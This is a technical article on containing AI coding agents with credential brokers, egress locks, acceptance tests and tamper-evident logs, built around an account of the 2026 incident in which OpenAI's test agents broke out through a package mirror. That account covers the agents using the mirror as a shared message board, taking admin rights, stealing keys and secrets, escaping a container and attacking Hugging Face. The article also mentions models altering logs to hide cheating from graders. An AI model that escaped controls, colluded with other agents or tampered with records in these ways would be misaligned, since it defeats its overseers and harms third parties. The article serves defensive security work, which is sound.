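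The rule for one repository comes from NVIDIA's *Grant GitHub Push Access to a Sandboxed Agent*. In this tutorial, the agent starts with read-only access, and its first push fails. The proxy's log shows the method and path of the refused request, and the operator writes a rule to permit them. This is a good way to find out what an agent needs, as long as the operator checks whether each refused request was part of the agent's job. NVIDIA suggests having a second coding agent draft the rule, then checking that the rule grants only the intended access.

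The tutorial's finished policy shows how hard that check is. It also permits POST requests to GitHub's GraphQL address, because GitHub's command-line tool needs them. NVIDIA describes the policy as denying access to repositories that it doesn't list, but the path of a GraphQL request doesn't name a repository. The tutorial uses a type of token that covers every repository its owner can reach, so the agent could change any of them through GraphQL. A separate block for Python packages lists both GitHub hosts again with no restriction on method or path. It applies only to Python and its package tools, but a coding agent can run Python. The tutorial also has the user paste the token into the conversation, where the agent can read it. None of this matters much for the scratch repository that NVIDIA recommends, but someone could easily copy the policy for real work.

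The simplest fix for the GraphQL problem is to use a GitHub token limited to one repository, because the limit applies whichever path the agent uses. The rule with named operations excludes GraphQL, so the agent has to open its pull request through GitHub's ordinary interface instead of the command-line tool.

Even that rule can't control which branch the agent changes, because the path of a git push identifies only the repository and the branch name is in the body. GitHub's branch protection has to stop the agent from overwriting the main branch. If an agent only answers questions about the code, the operator can disallow write operations. NVIDIA's read-only setting permits only GET and two other harmless methods, so it would also block ordinary git downloads, which use POST.

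### Requests that match no rule

An agent will eventually request a host that no rule mentions. By default, Infisical's agent proxy forwards the request without adding a credential. Infisical calls this the normal mode, because agents read documentation, copy public code and install packages, none of which needs a brokered credential. This keeps the stored keys safe but leaves the agent with open internet access. The agent could send acme/shop's source code to an attacker's server, and the log would record it like any other request that needed no credential.

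In blocking mode, the proxy answers requests to unlisted hosts with an error. Agent Vault has a similar policy named "Access bundle hosts only", where an access bundle is the list of services one agent may use. Blocking is the right choice for any agent that handles confidential data, but every documentation site the agent needs has to be on the list, and jobs will fail until the list is complete. An operator can shorten this period by first running the agent on harmless work in forwarding mode. Agent Vault's log marks each request that it forwarded without a credential, and the hosts in those requests form a first draft of the list.

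The broker should refuse requests quickly and clearly. When simedw's team ran Claude Code behind a proxy, Claude Code contacted some extra addresses at start-up and hung if the reply wasn't in the form it expected. The team now immediately returns a "not found" error for those requests.

A broker that blocks unknown hosts may still let through requests to known services that the agent lacks permission to use. Infisical's agent proxy forwards these requests as the agent sent them. GitHub would normally reject a request with no valid token, but it would accept one with an attacker's token, so a missing permission in this proxy doesn't stop the agent from reaching the service.

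### Separating the decision from the credentials

All these rules run in the program that also holds the keys. *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026) proposes separating the two jobs. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Hartman, an instructor at the security training organisation SANS Institute, dated it 29 March 2026. It was due to expire on 30 September and was never a standard.

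In CB4A, an agent that needs access sends a signed request stating the service, the action, the duration and the reason. A policy component, which has no access to credentials, checks the agent's identity, the operator's rules and the agent's past behaviour. If it approves the request, it signs the decision and passes it to a delivery component, which accepts only signed approvals. The delivery component takes the long-lived credential from a vault and uses it to create a token that lasts seconds or minutes. In Hartman's example, an agent gets 60 seconds to post a summary in one Slack channel.

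The policy component has to interpret whatever an agent sends it, so it is a likely place for an exploitable flaw. An attacker who takes it over gets no stored credentials, but could approve an agent's requests and collect short-lived tokens until the operator shuts the component down. The most dangerous operations would still need a person's approval, which a separate service handles.

Separating approval from credential storage protects less when an attacker compromises the credential store. Hartman, in *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy*, notes that this attacker can't approve requests. But someone who holds the real GitHub token can use it without the broker's approval. The draft rates a break-in at the delivery component as its only critical threat.

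The same article describes an agent that reads server statistics, queries a database, files tickets and sends Slack messages. Hartman argues that an attacker who tricks the agent while it holds a 60-second token for the statistics can't move on to the other services, because their tokens don't exist yet. This is true if the attacker only steals the token, but one who keeps control of the agent can have it request the others, and the policy component automatically approves low-risk requests that fit the agent's normal behaviour.

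CB4A sorts requests into three tiers. Low-risk requests pass automatically, riskier ones wait for a person's approval, and administrative or destructive ones also require that person to confirm with a security key or similar device. A request fails if nobody answers it in time, which by default is five minutes in the middle tier. To counter careless approval, Hartman proposes measures such as limiting how many requests an agent can make and occasionally sending suspicious-looking test requests to check whether approvers are paying attention. The policy component must ignore the agent's stated reason, so a persuasive lie can't influence it. The person who approves the riskier requests does see that reason and can be persuaded by it, so some risk remains, although Hartman concludes that the rule removes it entirely.

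Hartman recommends giving the agent a short-lived token and letting it call the service directly. He treats a proxy that adds the credential as a fallback, because it slows every request and everything stops if it fails. Posta, in *Credential Injection Patterns for AI Agents*, argues that the proxy should be the default and the direct token the fallback. CB4A ties each token to a cryptographic key so that a thief can't use the token alone, but the service has to check for that key, and GitHub's personal tokens and most others don't support this. The agent would also briefly hold a working credential. Posta's company sells this kind of proxy, but making the broker the only network exit supports the same conclusion, because an agent that calls GitHub directly needs a route around the broker.

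The two approaches also work together. GitHub can issue short-lived tokens for a chosen set of repositories. A delivery component could request a token for one repository and give it to the proxy instead of to the agent. The proxy, which reads the agent's traffic, would then never hold the long-lived credential, and a flaw in the proxy would expose only that repository for a short time.

### Packages and web pages

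The coding agent also needs software packages and documentation, which come from many places and rarely require a credential. The operator can allow live access to the web, filter it, or put copies of the packages and documentation on the agent's machine in advance.

Live access is the most convenient and protects data the least. Restricting it to GET requests helps little, because an agent can still send a password to an attacker's server by including it in the address of the page it requests. If a task needs open browsing, a separate agent with no access to the source code can do it and report back. Anthropic notes that this helper can return structured facts instead of raw text, which shields the main agent from injected instructions. The main agent must still treat the report as untrusted, because a malicious page may have misled the helper.

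Filtered access limits the agent to chosen package servers and documentation sites. For Python packages, NVIDIA's example needs only two hosts, pypi.org and files.pythonhosted.org. The rules should permit only downloads. The main JavaScript registry, npm, accepts new packages at the same host that supplies them, so a rule that checks only the host would let the agent publish the company's code with an attacker's account. The operator should also check which hosts any ready-made setting allows, because Rehberger's uploads went out under one called "Package managers only".

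Filtering by host doesn't make packages from allowed hosts safe. Hartman recalls that in March 2026 attackers put a credential-stealing program into Python packages for LiteLLM, a widely used gateway to language models. An agent that installed the latest version at the time would have run it. On a locked host with brokered credentials, the program would have found mostly placeholders and had no direct way to send anything out, but it could still have altered the agent's work.

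A separate machine can fill a cache in advance with chosen versions of packages and documentation, and the agent gets a read-only copy. Fetching a package then sends no request out of the agent host, so it can't leak anything. The operator can also wait a few days before adding a new version, in case someone finds that it's malicious. But the agent gets stuck if it needs something missing from the copy, and security fixes arrive late unless someone refreshes the copy. A server that fetches missing packages on demand is often called a cache too, but it has a live connection, and the agent could attack it as OpenAI's agents did in July.

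For the coding agent, a prepared copy of the project's existing dependencies would cover most jobs. For the rest, the broker can allow downloads from one or two package registries. If the work is too confidential for that, a person can add each new package to the copy.

### What the agent can do with access it is supposed to have

A permitted service often has wider access than the agent does. The agent's transitive reach is what it can reach through such services. For example, GitHub can run a project's tests on its own servers whenever someone pushes a change. Those servers normally have open internet access, and the project may have given them credentials for publishing its software. A coding agent that can't connect to an unknown website can therefore push a test that does. The test reaches the broker as part of an ordinary push to acme/shop, so the operator has to limit this at GitHub,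 by requiring approval before tests run on the agent's branches or by keeping credentials out of those tests.

Data can also end up somewhere the filter was meant to block. Smalley (2026) reports in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that the security company AIR found a way to get data past the allowlist of Vercel's sandbox through an approved server.

Brokering prevents theft of the GitHub token but not misuse of it. If an attacker uses a bug report to trick the agent into adding a back door to acme/shop, the resulting pull request uses the right method, path and token, so no rule about requests can distinguish it from a good one. Anthropic observes that the log of such an attack shows only a successful, authorised call. A developer who reads the change before merging it may catch the back door, so the agent's token shouldn't have permission to merge.

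## Protecting the broker from the agent

A broker's rules limit the agent only while the broker's software works as intended. An attacker who controls the agent and finds no other exit will therefore try to break into the broker. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, which had no direct internet access, attacked a service that did and reached Hugging Face through it. The incident is the best available test of a design with a single permitted exit, although the service wasn't a credential broker.

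### The environment

OpenAI ran each agent in its own container, with a command shell, Python and tools for installing packages. In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as highly isolated. Agents could use the network only to install software from an internal package mirror, a server that keeps copies of packages from public registries and fetches any that are missing. The mirror was JFrog's Artifactory, which OpenAI hosted itself. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the mirror had internet access only for downloading packages.

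The mirror was partly a security measure, since without it the containers would have had to contact public registries directly. But it also let every agent send requests to a large program with an internet connection. Many jobs logged in to that program with the same credential. Some jobs outside these tests could also reach websites through a web cache that applied central rules.

### From the first notes to the break-in

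The trouble began during training, when some agents lacked files they needed. On 8 May an agent with a spreadsheet task couldn't open the documents that the task linked to. It tried to get internet access through the mirror and failed, but left a file there. On 12 May another agent left a note on the mirror asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the mirror as a message board. They didn't need an exploit, because the shared credential let them write files.

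On 26 May, agents got the mirror to send requests to outside addresses for them. The same day, agents in an unrelated job used the web cache to write to Hugging Face's website. They logged in with other people's access tokens, which they had found online, and set up a small relay there to fetch other websites.

On 26 June, agents used the shared credential and an unknown flaw in the mirror to gain administrator access to it. They later ran their own commands on it. Their activity overloaded the mirror on 4 July, and OpenAI took it offline the next day.

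The rebuilt mirror came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July. OpenAI had removed the shared credential from new jobs, blocked the vulnerable routes and restricted the types of request agents could make. Three attempts to reach outside addresses failed that day. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and at 00:06 on 8 July agents reached the internet again, just under 47 hours after the rebuilt mirror came online.

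The clearest test of an egress lock came the next day, when an agent with root on the virtual machine containing its sandbox tried to connect to the internet. OpenAI's outbound controls blocked the connection, but the agent then got out through the mirror.

By then the agents had a new message board, also on the mirror. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents and over 70,000 messages and files on it between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of those agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, running code on 41 of its production servers and downloading four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have since said their models hacked real systems during testing.

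On 13 July, agents ran code inside the rebuilt mirror and stole the key it used to sign access tokens. Six days later, agents in another test found the key in a part of the mirror's storage that anyone could read, and made themselves administrators again. That day, agents also read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud, including credentials for its security monitoring tool, and used the kernel exploit to escape the mirror's container.

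| Boundary | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Outbound controls on the sandbox | 9 July | Held against an agent with root on the surrounding virtual machine |
| Separation of the sandbox from that virtual machine | 9 July | Failed twice |
| Limit on what the mirror would fetch | 26 May, 8 July | Failed before and after the rebuild |
| Mirror's administrator rights | 26 June, 9 July, 13 July | Failed in June, held on 9 July, failed again on 13 July |
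| Separation between agents | 12 May, 8 July | Failed, because all the agents could write to the mirror |
| Web cache's rules | 26 May | Did not stop agents from writing to an outside website |
| Mirror's container and kernel | 19 July | Failed |

The outbound controls worked as an egress lock should, but they couldn't contain the agent once it used a permitted service that had its own outbound network access.

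### Working out transitive reach

Operators usually judge each entry on an allowlist by what data could leave through it. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) argues that they should also ask what the agent could reach if it took over the service. An agent's transitive reach therefore includes both what a service does for the agent when it works as designed, such as the web cache that passed on write requests, and what the service's machine can do once the agent controls it.

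To find both parts, an operator can start with the services that the agent host may contact. For each one, the operator lists where its machine can connect, which credentials it holds and which other machines rely on it, then repeats the exercise for every service on that list. For the coding agent that works on acme/shop, the first steps look like this:

| Service | Reach when it works as designed | Reach if the agent takes it over |
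|---|---|---|
| Broker | Requests that the rules permit | Every address open to the broker's machine, and every credential the broker can obtain |
| GitHub, through the broker | acme/shop and the servers that run its tests | Outside the operator's control |
| Package mirror, if there is one | Packages from the chosen registries | Every address open to the mirror's machine, and every computer that installs software from it |

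The last column usually covers much more than the operator intended. In the worked rule set for two machines, for example, the broker can contact any public address on port 443, so an agent that took over the broker could reach nearly the whole web.

### How far a package mirror resembles a broker

A credential broker has the same position in the network as OpenAI's mirror. It accepts requests from untrusted agents, can connect to hosts they can't, and often serves many agents at once. A broker can be much harder to break into than the mirror, mainly because it can be much smaller.

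Artifactory handles more than a dozen kinds of package, each with its own rules for finding and storing files. JFrog published 43 flaws in it between 27 July and 28 August 2026. At least six of them could make the server send requests that it shouldn't, and five of those six were in code for one particular kind of repository, such as Cargo or Terraform. Closer scrutiny after the incident probably explains part of the total, but the product is also still growing. According to JFrog's *Artifactory Self-Managed Releases*, the 27 July version that fixed several of the flaws also added three kinds of repository and two background services.

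A broker needs none of this because it can forward a web request without knowing what kind of package the reply contains. Its code can still have flaws, as Ghosh found in Tracekit Box's proxy, but there is less code to check.

A mirror also has to store and share what it fetches, while a broker can forward a reply without storing it. From 9 July, OpenAI's agents exploited the mirror's storage to save their own software there under a trusted name. Any machine that then requested the trusted software could have received the agents' software instead, though OpenAI found no sign that this happened.

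A compromised broker is in one respect more dangerous than a compromised mirror, because a mirror may hold a few credentials while holding them is the broker's purpose. Infisical says that brokering shrinks the area exposed to credential theft from every agent to the broker, which also means that one successful attack on the broker can expose every credential it holds.

Attackers have already exploited a flaw in a program of this type, the LiteLLM gateway, which holds a company's keys for many model providers and whose packages had been poisoned in March 2026. OSV's *LiteLLM* places the flaw in the step that checks the caller's key, and says it could let an attacker read the gateway's database without a valid key. The maintainers published an advisory on 20 April, and SecurityWeek's *Fresh LiteLLM Vulnerability Exploited Shortly After Disclosure* reports that attacks followed within days.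 A broker's login check runs before the broker has identified the caller, so it deserves at least as much scrutiny as the code that handles credentials.

### Whether a better configuration would have held

*The AI escape is a red herring*, a TechRadar opinion piece by the chief executive of Coder, a development-environment software company, argues that a properly configured sandbox would have changed the outcome. It uses a public scheme that rates each part of a sandbox from 0 (no enforcement) to 4 (the protected resource doesn't exist inside the sandbox). It rates OpenAI's network boundary at about 2, meaning the agent couldn't bypass it from inside but an operator could reconfigure it.

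OpenAI says it had tested and validated the sandbox, and that the agents combined previously unknown flaws in the mirror. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) confirms that the flaws were new to JFrog, so operators could not have patched them beforehand.

The rating scheme also doesn't account for flaws in the broker. It gives its top score of 4 to a sandbox with no network device, so Tracekit Box and Airlock would both earn it, even though both send the agent's requests to a broker that has a network connection. A flaw in that broker could let the agent out, just as the mirror did.

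Configuration did matter, though. According to JFrog's release notes, the flaws fixed on 27 July could combine into a critical attack if the operator had switched on anonymous access, which is off by default. OpenAI probably had it on, because after the rebuild the agents wrote to the mirror without logging in. This isn't certain, since JFrog has also disclosed a flaw that could expose an anonymous user's token with the setting off. The default would not have been safe for long either, because on 28 August JFrog disclosed another flaw that, under the default configuration, could give administrator rights to anyone who could reach the server.

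The mirror's open internet connection mattered more than its login settings. It needed to reach only a limited set of package registries, but it could reach any website. If a separate firewall had restricted it to those registries, the agents would have gained much less from exploiting the same unknown flaw. Artifactory can also mirror Hugging Face, the company the agents attacked, so including it in the list of allowed registries would still have left a route to it.

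flyingpenguin's *Black Hat OpenAI Presentation Digs a Deeper Hole* criticises OpenAI for missing egress controls and for removing the intruders in July without fixing the root cause. The first criticism applies to the mirror but not to the sandbox, whose controls worked on 9 July. The second seems fair. The rebuild closed the agents' route to administrator rights and left the mirror's internet connection in place. A better configuration might not have kept the agents out of the mirror, but it could have left them with little to gain by breaking in.

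### What GitLab recommended and OpenAI changed

GitLab, which makes a platform for software development, drew four recommendations from the incident on 12 August:

1. Block the routes on a package mirror that a program installing packages never uses, such as those for administration and for renewing access tokens.
2. Restrict the mirror's own outbound connections to the registries it serves.
3. Monitor the mirror for anything that doesn't look like ordinary package downloads.
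4. Treat any internal service that untrusted code can reach as if it faced the internet.

Blocking unused routes takes little work and is worth doing, but it wouldn't have been enough to prevent the July escape. GitLab attributes that escape to two flaws, one of them in token renewal. OpenAI's later report shows that agents used the renewal flaw on 26 June and that the rebuild had closed it before the July escape. So OpenAI had applied part of the first recommendation by 6 July, and the agents still got out two days later.

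Restricting the mirror's connections would have helped most, because it doesn't require knowing which flaw the agent will find. Administrators who treated the mirror as a public server would probably also have blocked anonymous writes and kept its signing key out of readable storage.

OpenAI went further than GitLab. On 20 July it blocked its research sandboxes from accessing the mirror, Artifactory, and later removed the mirror from that environment completely. It also deleted the private links to the web cache and, at first, denied all outbound traffic from the sandboxes.

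The permanent design bars high-risk jobs from reaching the internet, either directly or through other services. For web content, they may use only a service that supplies cached copies, and only where a specific job needs it. One set of network controls surrounds the sandbox, and a separate set surrounds the whole group of machines. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that these jobs can still contact.

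Further controls are meant to stop a job or a compromised service from changing its own network restrictions. On 19 July, agents with stolen cloud credentials created public entry points to part of OpenAI's internal network. OpenAI says that compromising a single job or supporting service should no longer be enough to reach the internet. Its August report describes this design but gives no test results.

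OpenAI accepted from the start that the changes would slow its research, and in late August some of its work was only gradually resuming. Most operators can't copy OpenAI's most effective step. A company can replace a live package mirror with copies prepared in advance, but an agent that has to call GitHub and a model provider needs something to relay those calls.

### Hardening the broker

The broker should contain as little code as possible, because any feature that the agent can reach may have a flaw. It has to read a web request, match it to a rule, add a credential and forward it. It doesn't need plugins, which OpenAI's agents used to run commands on the mirror. JFrog disabled remote plugin installation by default on 5 September. If the agents need a live package mirror, it should run on another machine, so that its flaws don't expose the broker's credentials.

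Hartman's CB4A draft recommends that the component that handles credentials have no command shell and erase each long-lived credential from memory immediately after use. An attacker who breaks in then has fewer tools and finds fewer secrets at any one moment. Erasing credentials doesn't help if the attacker can make the broker fetch them again, so the broker's account at the secrets store should be able to read only the credentials its own agents use. Otherwise, one stolen login can open a large store, as with OpenAI's 956 secrets.

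**The broker's protocol should be narrow.** The agents escaped because the mirror would fetch addresses they chose. A broker has to refuse any host that isn't on its list, or agents could reach the open internet without exploiting a flaw. It should never connect to an address it finds in a request's headers or body. If a website answers with a redirect, the broker should return that answer to the agent instead of following it, so that the agent's next request has to pass the rules like any other.

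**The agent should not be able to reach the broker's administration interface.** OpenAI's agents could use their administrator rights because the mirror accepted administrative commands over a connection open to them. If the broker takes such commands on a separate port that is closed to the agent host, an agent cannot send them directly, even with a forged administrator token. An agent could still get around this rule by making the broker connect to itself. On 12 June, agents got the mirror to send a request to its own internal interface and return the answer. The broker should therefore refuse requests for its own address and for any private address, and should require a login even for connections from its own machine.

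Each agent run should have its own identity at the broker, and that identity should expire when the run ends. The mirror's shared credential gave many unrelated jobs the same permissions, and one of the agents' attacks began with it. Short lifetimes also matter. On 9 July, the rebuilt mirror issued anonymous tokens that were valid for a year.

**Agents should not share storage.** Agents that can't communicate have to discover each flaw separately. On the message board, one agent's discovery became available to hundreds of others, including those that started later. Removing upload rights didn't prevent this. Wijk and colleagues found that the permissions needed to install packages were enough to post messages on the rebuilt mirror. The agents had first noticed each other because the mirror showed what others had recently fetched.

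A broker can also become shared storage between agents if it caches replies or lets them read a common log. It should either keep no cache or keep a separate cache for each run and delete it afterwards. This doesn't remove all shared storage, because two agents with write access to the acme/shop repository could still leave each other notes in its branches. Separate repositories, or read-only access for agents that don't need to write, would reduce this risk.

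**Limits on the broker's outbound connections.** The broker's outbound rule should be much tighter than the one in the worked rule set. For the coding agent, the broker needs to reach GitHub, the model provider and perhaps two package servers. It also needs to reach its secrets store and, because attackers exploit new flaws within days, a source of updates. It doesn't need to reach the cloud's metadata address, other internal machines or the agent host. Blocking new connections to the agent host also stops attackers from using a compromised broker to attack the agents it serves.

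A separate machine has to limit the broker's network access, because a compromised broker can't be relied on to limit itself. An ordinary firewall can't easily keep up with GitHub's changing IP addresses, but a small gateway can filter connections by reading only their hostnames. The gateway doesn't need to decrypt traffic or hold credentials, so it can be simpler than the broker. It should look up the address of each permitted hostname itself instead of accepting one from the broker.

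The gateway helps most when its failures are independent of the broker's. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent has a 5% chance of making the broker contact any address it likes and a 5% chance of getting past the gateway. If these chances are independent, the agent has a 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% chance of reaching an arbitrary website. If the gateway runs the same proxy software as the broker, one flaw may defeat both, and the risk could be close to 5%. The risk could also be that high if the broker's cloud account can edit the gateway's rules.

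The gateway can't protect credentials that an attacker has already taken from the broker. Someone who controls the broker could use the GitHub token straight away, or post it in a public comment on GitHub, which the gateway has to allow. Only the token's permissions then limit the damage.

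## Testing the boundary and watching it in use

Someone has to try to break the network lock and the broker's rules before anyone relies on them. The operator should do this as root on the agent host, because the design assumes that the agent will get root too. The agent shouldn't test its own boundary, because it could rewrite the results. ControlPlane's *sandbox-probe*, which announces a program for mapping a sandbox's limits from the inside, warns that the program doesn't guard against this.

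### An acceptance test

The test host should have the same disk image and network rules as the real one, but no real credentials. The operator also needs a server outside the network, with both an IPv4 and an IPv6 address, and a domain whose DNS server logs every lookup. Before testing, the operator should remove the proxy settings and switch off the agent host's own firewall, because an agent with root access could do the same. Otherwise, a blocked connection may show only that the host's own firewall works.

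The port in the table comes from the example rule set for two machines. The codes 407 (the proxy requires a login) and 403 (forbidden) are what Infisical's agent proxy returns, according to Infisical's *Security & Architecture*. Other brokers may refuse differently.

| Check from the agent host | Expected result | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| Read a test repository through the broker | Succeeds | The network or the broker is faulty, so blocked connections in the other checks prove nothing |
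| Connect directly to the outside server, by name and by IPv4 address | Nothing reaches the server | The egress lock is missing or has a gap |
| Connect to the same server over IPv6 | Nothing reaches the server | The lock covers only IPv4 |
| Send the server UDP packets and a ping | Nothing reaches the server | The lock covers only TCP |
| Look up a name under the test domain, first with the default DNS server and then with a public one | No answer, and no lookup in the domain's log | The agent can leak data in the names it looks up |
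| Request the metadata address, 169.254.169.254 | No answer | The agent may be able to collect the server's cloud credentials |
| Connect to another agent's machine, on a port known to be open there | No connection | One compromised agent can attack the next |
| Connect to the broker's administrative port, 14321 | No connection | The agent can attack the broker's management interface |
| Send the broker a request without a valid token | 407 | Any machine that can reach the broker may be able to use it |
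| Ask the broker for the outside server, which isn't on its list | 403, and nothing reaches the server | The broker forwards requests to unknown hosts, so the agent has open internet access |
| Ask the broker for the metadata address and for the broker's own address | Refused | The agent can use the broker to reach internal services |

Aident AI, which has its own credential broker, says in *How to Test AI Agent Sandbox Network Isolation* that one permitted request has to succeed, because a broken network or a missing certificate would also make every forbidden request fail. It advises against requesting the metadata paths that return credentials, since the base address is enough to show whether the agent can reach the metadata service.

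The operator should judge the outside connections by the test server's log, not by what appears on the agent host. A packet can carry data out even if no reply comes back, and a connection can look open on the host when nothing has got out. *Sandbox Network Isolation* describes an example of the second problem in the system where METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, runs its agents. In some of METR's sandboxes, the proxy accepts each connection before it has reached the destination, so a port scan shows every port as open.

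### What a pass leaves untested

Passing an acceptance test shows that the rules are in place and apply to ordinary requests. It doesn't show that the broker's code is sound, because an exploit usually depends on a request the developers didn't expect. OpenAI's rebuilt package mirror refused three requests for outside addresses on 6 July, as an acceptance test would require, but agents got out through it two days later.

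Finding these flaws requires other methods, such as reviewing the broker's code, sending it malformed input as Ghosh did, or letting a capable model attack a copy of it. OpenAI is developing tools that use its own models to attack its research environments regularly. If a model fails to break the broker, that is useful evidence, but only about what that model could do in the time it had.

The operator should repeat the acceptance test after any change to the disk image, the network rules, the broker or its allowlist. The test is also worth running on a regular schedule, because gaps can come from several seemingly unrelated changes made over days or weeks, as OpenAI points out.

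Reading the configuration is a useful extra check but can mislead. METR advises its users to inspect the final network rules before a sensitive run, since its system doesn't yet test them automatically. When METR's proxy serves a sandbox, the sandbox's own list of permitted domains is empty and the real list is in the proxy's policy. Someone who read only the sandbox's list would conclude that the agent had no outside access.

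### Scoring a sandbox from 0 to 4

The acceptance test checks one installation. To compare designs, an operator can use the public scheme announced in georgebuilds' *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, which came out in March 2026 and is still open for community review. It divides a sandbox into seven layers and scores the strength of each:

- **0, none:** nothing enforces a limit.
- **1, cooperative:** the agent can ignore the limit, as with proxy settings.
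- **2, software-enforced:** a separate program applies a limit that the agent can't bypass from inside, but the operator can change it.
- **3, kernel-enforced:** the kernel applies a limit that nobody can loosen during the session, including the operator.
- **4, structural:** the protected thing doesn't exist inside the sandbox.

A second score, from 0 to 3, measures how finely the operator can adjust each limit. The scoring guide, *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, lists scores for typical mechanisms and adds some general rules. For example, a layer that depends on the boundary between agent and host can't score higher than that boundary.

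The table rates the strength of two setups for the coding agent. In the first, the agent and the broker run in separate containers on one machine, proxy settings direct traffic to the broker, and the broker permits any request to GitHub. The second is the two-machine design with the worked rule set. The agent runs in its own virtual machine, and the broker permits only named operations.

| Layer | Two containers, proxy settings | Two machines, egress lock |
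|---|---|---|
| Separation from the host | 2: containers share a kernel | 4: the agent has its own virtual machine |
| Processor, memory and disk limits | 3: the host's kernel sets them | 4: the virtual machine has a fixed size |
| Files | 2: the agent gets only the project folder, but the shared kernel enforces this | 4: the agent has a separate disk |
| Network | 1: programs can ignore the proxy settings | 2: the provider's firewall blocks other routes, but the operator can change it |
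| Credentials | 2: the broker holds them on the same kernel | 4: they never enter the agent host |
| Actions | 0: any GitHub request passes | 2: the broker checks the method and path |
| Records | 1: the system logs when the container starts and stops | 1: the broker logs requests but not local commands |

Two of these scores needed judgement. The guide normally gives a credential proxy a 4, on the assumption that escaping the sandbox doesn't defeat the proxy. That assumption is wrong for a broker on the same kernel as the sandbox, so the first design gets a 2.

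A cloud firewall gets a 2 because its operator can change it, while a filter fixed in the agent's own kernel can get a 3. But a kernel exploit would remove the filter and leave the cloud firewall untouched, so for an agent that may get root, where a limit runs can matter more than its score.

The scheme also uses the layer scores to determine which threats a sandbox addresses. Data theft counts as addressed if the files, network and credentials layers all score at least 2. The two-container design fails this test because its network layer scores below 2. The two-machine design passes, but its agent could still put confidential code in a pull request.

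These grades are based only on the designs, so they would count as preliminary under the guide. Most published grades have the same weakness. According to the TechRadar opinion piece that graded OpenAI's sandbox, nearly all the scores for the project's 26 products come from documentation instead of hands-on tests.

The project's ast-probe program runs inside a sandbox and scores it automatically. It may misidentify some virtual machines as unprotected computers, and it can't detect logs kept outside the sandbox. Its network tests contact only well-known public addresses, so they can't replace the checks on the broker's ports and neighbouring machines.

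TechRadar's piece identifies two further gaps. The scheme doesn't score what happens after containment fails, or how quickly a warning reaches a person.

### What ordinary traffic looks like

A warning is only useful if the operator knows what normal activity looks like. In the 12 agent tasks that Abdollahi and colleagues used to test Airlock, each task lasted about a minute and a half and opened 14.6 new HTTPS connections on average, or roughly one every six seconds, mostly to the model. The coding agent should call the model at a similar rate, download the code at the start and a few packages along the way, then push its changes and open a pull request at the end. The operator can measure this on harmless jobs first.

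Small departures from expected traffic are common. A program that ignores the proxy settings will cause a few blocked connections at the firewall, and an agent looking for documentation will ask for some unlisted hosts. But a coding job gives an agent no reason to try many ports on neighbouring machines, ask the broker for a private address, log in to GitHub with an unfamiliar token, or send a placeholder to the wrong service. Large uploads and requests that continue after the job should have ended also deserve attention.

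The broker also needs watching. Airlock records both the connections that the agent requests and those that leave the broker's machine, so an operator can compare them. An operator with a separate gateway beyond the broker can make the same comparison using the gateway's log. If that log shows a connection that matches neither an agent's request nor the broker's routine traffic, someone may have taken over the broker.

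OpenAI is adding tripwires, decoys that only an intruder would touch. For a brokered agent, the decoy could be a placeholder credential that no job needs. Any request containing it would mean something had searched the agent host for credentials and tried to use what it found.

None of this reliably catches misuse of a permitted service, so a person still has to review the agent's pull requests.

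### Keeping records where the agent can't change them

An agent with root can delete or rewrite any log on its own machine. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide cheating from automated graders. When OpenAI saw models try to alter the record of their tool use, the attempts never affected the copies that its graders and monitors read.

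A broker on another machine is a natural place to start a log, since every request passes through it. METR's proxy runs outside the sandbox and records each forwarded request's method, host, path, result and the rule that allowed it. METR says that blocking doesn't depend on this log and warns that the log can lose records. A missing entry therefore doesn't prove that nothing happened.

The broker should also send its records elsewhere promptly, because an attacker who takes over the broker could rewrite its log. A simple solution is a storage account where the broker can add records but not change or delete them. Tracekit Box and Airlock go further by making their records tamper-evident, so an outsider can detect changes.

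Both use a hash chain, in which each record includes a hash of the one before it. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a piece of data. Altering an old record breaks the chain from that point on. Someone who controls the whole log could still recalculate every hash, so the systems also need something that an attacker can't rewrite.

In Tracekit Box, this is a signature from the signer, the program on the host that approves each connection. Ghosh treats the silent loss of a record as worse than having no record, because a reader couldn't tell whether an event didn't happen or wasn't recorded. If the signer stops responding, Tracekit Box refuses every later request. If Tracekit Box can't save an important record, such as the use of a secret, it stops the virtual machine and notes the loss. The drawback is that a fault in the signer stops the agent's work.

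At the end of a job, the operator can export the records as a file that anyone can check offline. Ghosh's demonstration run contained 102 signed records. How much such a file proves depends on who could have used the signing key. In all of Ghosh's reported runs, the signer ran under the same user account as the program that manages the virtual machines, so any process in that account could have forged a record. Even if the signer has its own account, root can still forge records. A witness on another computer can countersign the log at intervals, which exposes any later changes to the part it has signed.

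Airlock sends its records to Azure Confidential Ledger, an outside service that accepts new entries but never changes old ones. A new HTTPS connection waits until the ledger holds its record, but file operations don't. The wait averaged 259 milliseconds and made the test tasks about 4% slower. If an attacker takes over the broker's machine, the records made before the break-in survive, except perhaps for the last few seconds of file operations, DNS lookups and unencrypted web requests. Later records can't be trusted as evidence, because the attacker then controls the program that writes them.

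### What isolation hides from security software

Many companies install endpoint detection software, which monitors the programs on each computer for signs of an attack. When corporate security teams evaluated Cowork, they asked why this software couldn't inspect activity inside it. Anthropic explains that the virtual machine that contained Claude also kept the security software out. On the user's computer, the whole virtual machine appeared as a single hypervisor process.

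Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards but acknowledges that this isn't live monitoring. A company that moves an agent into a virtual machine may therefore lose warnings it used to get when the agent ran directly on a laptop.

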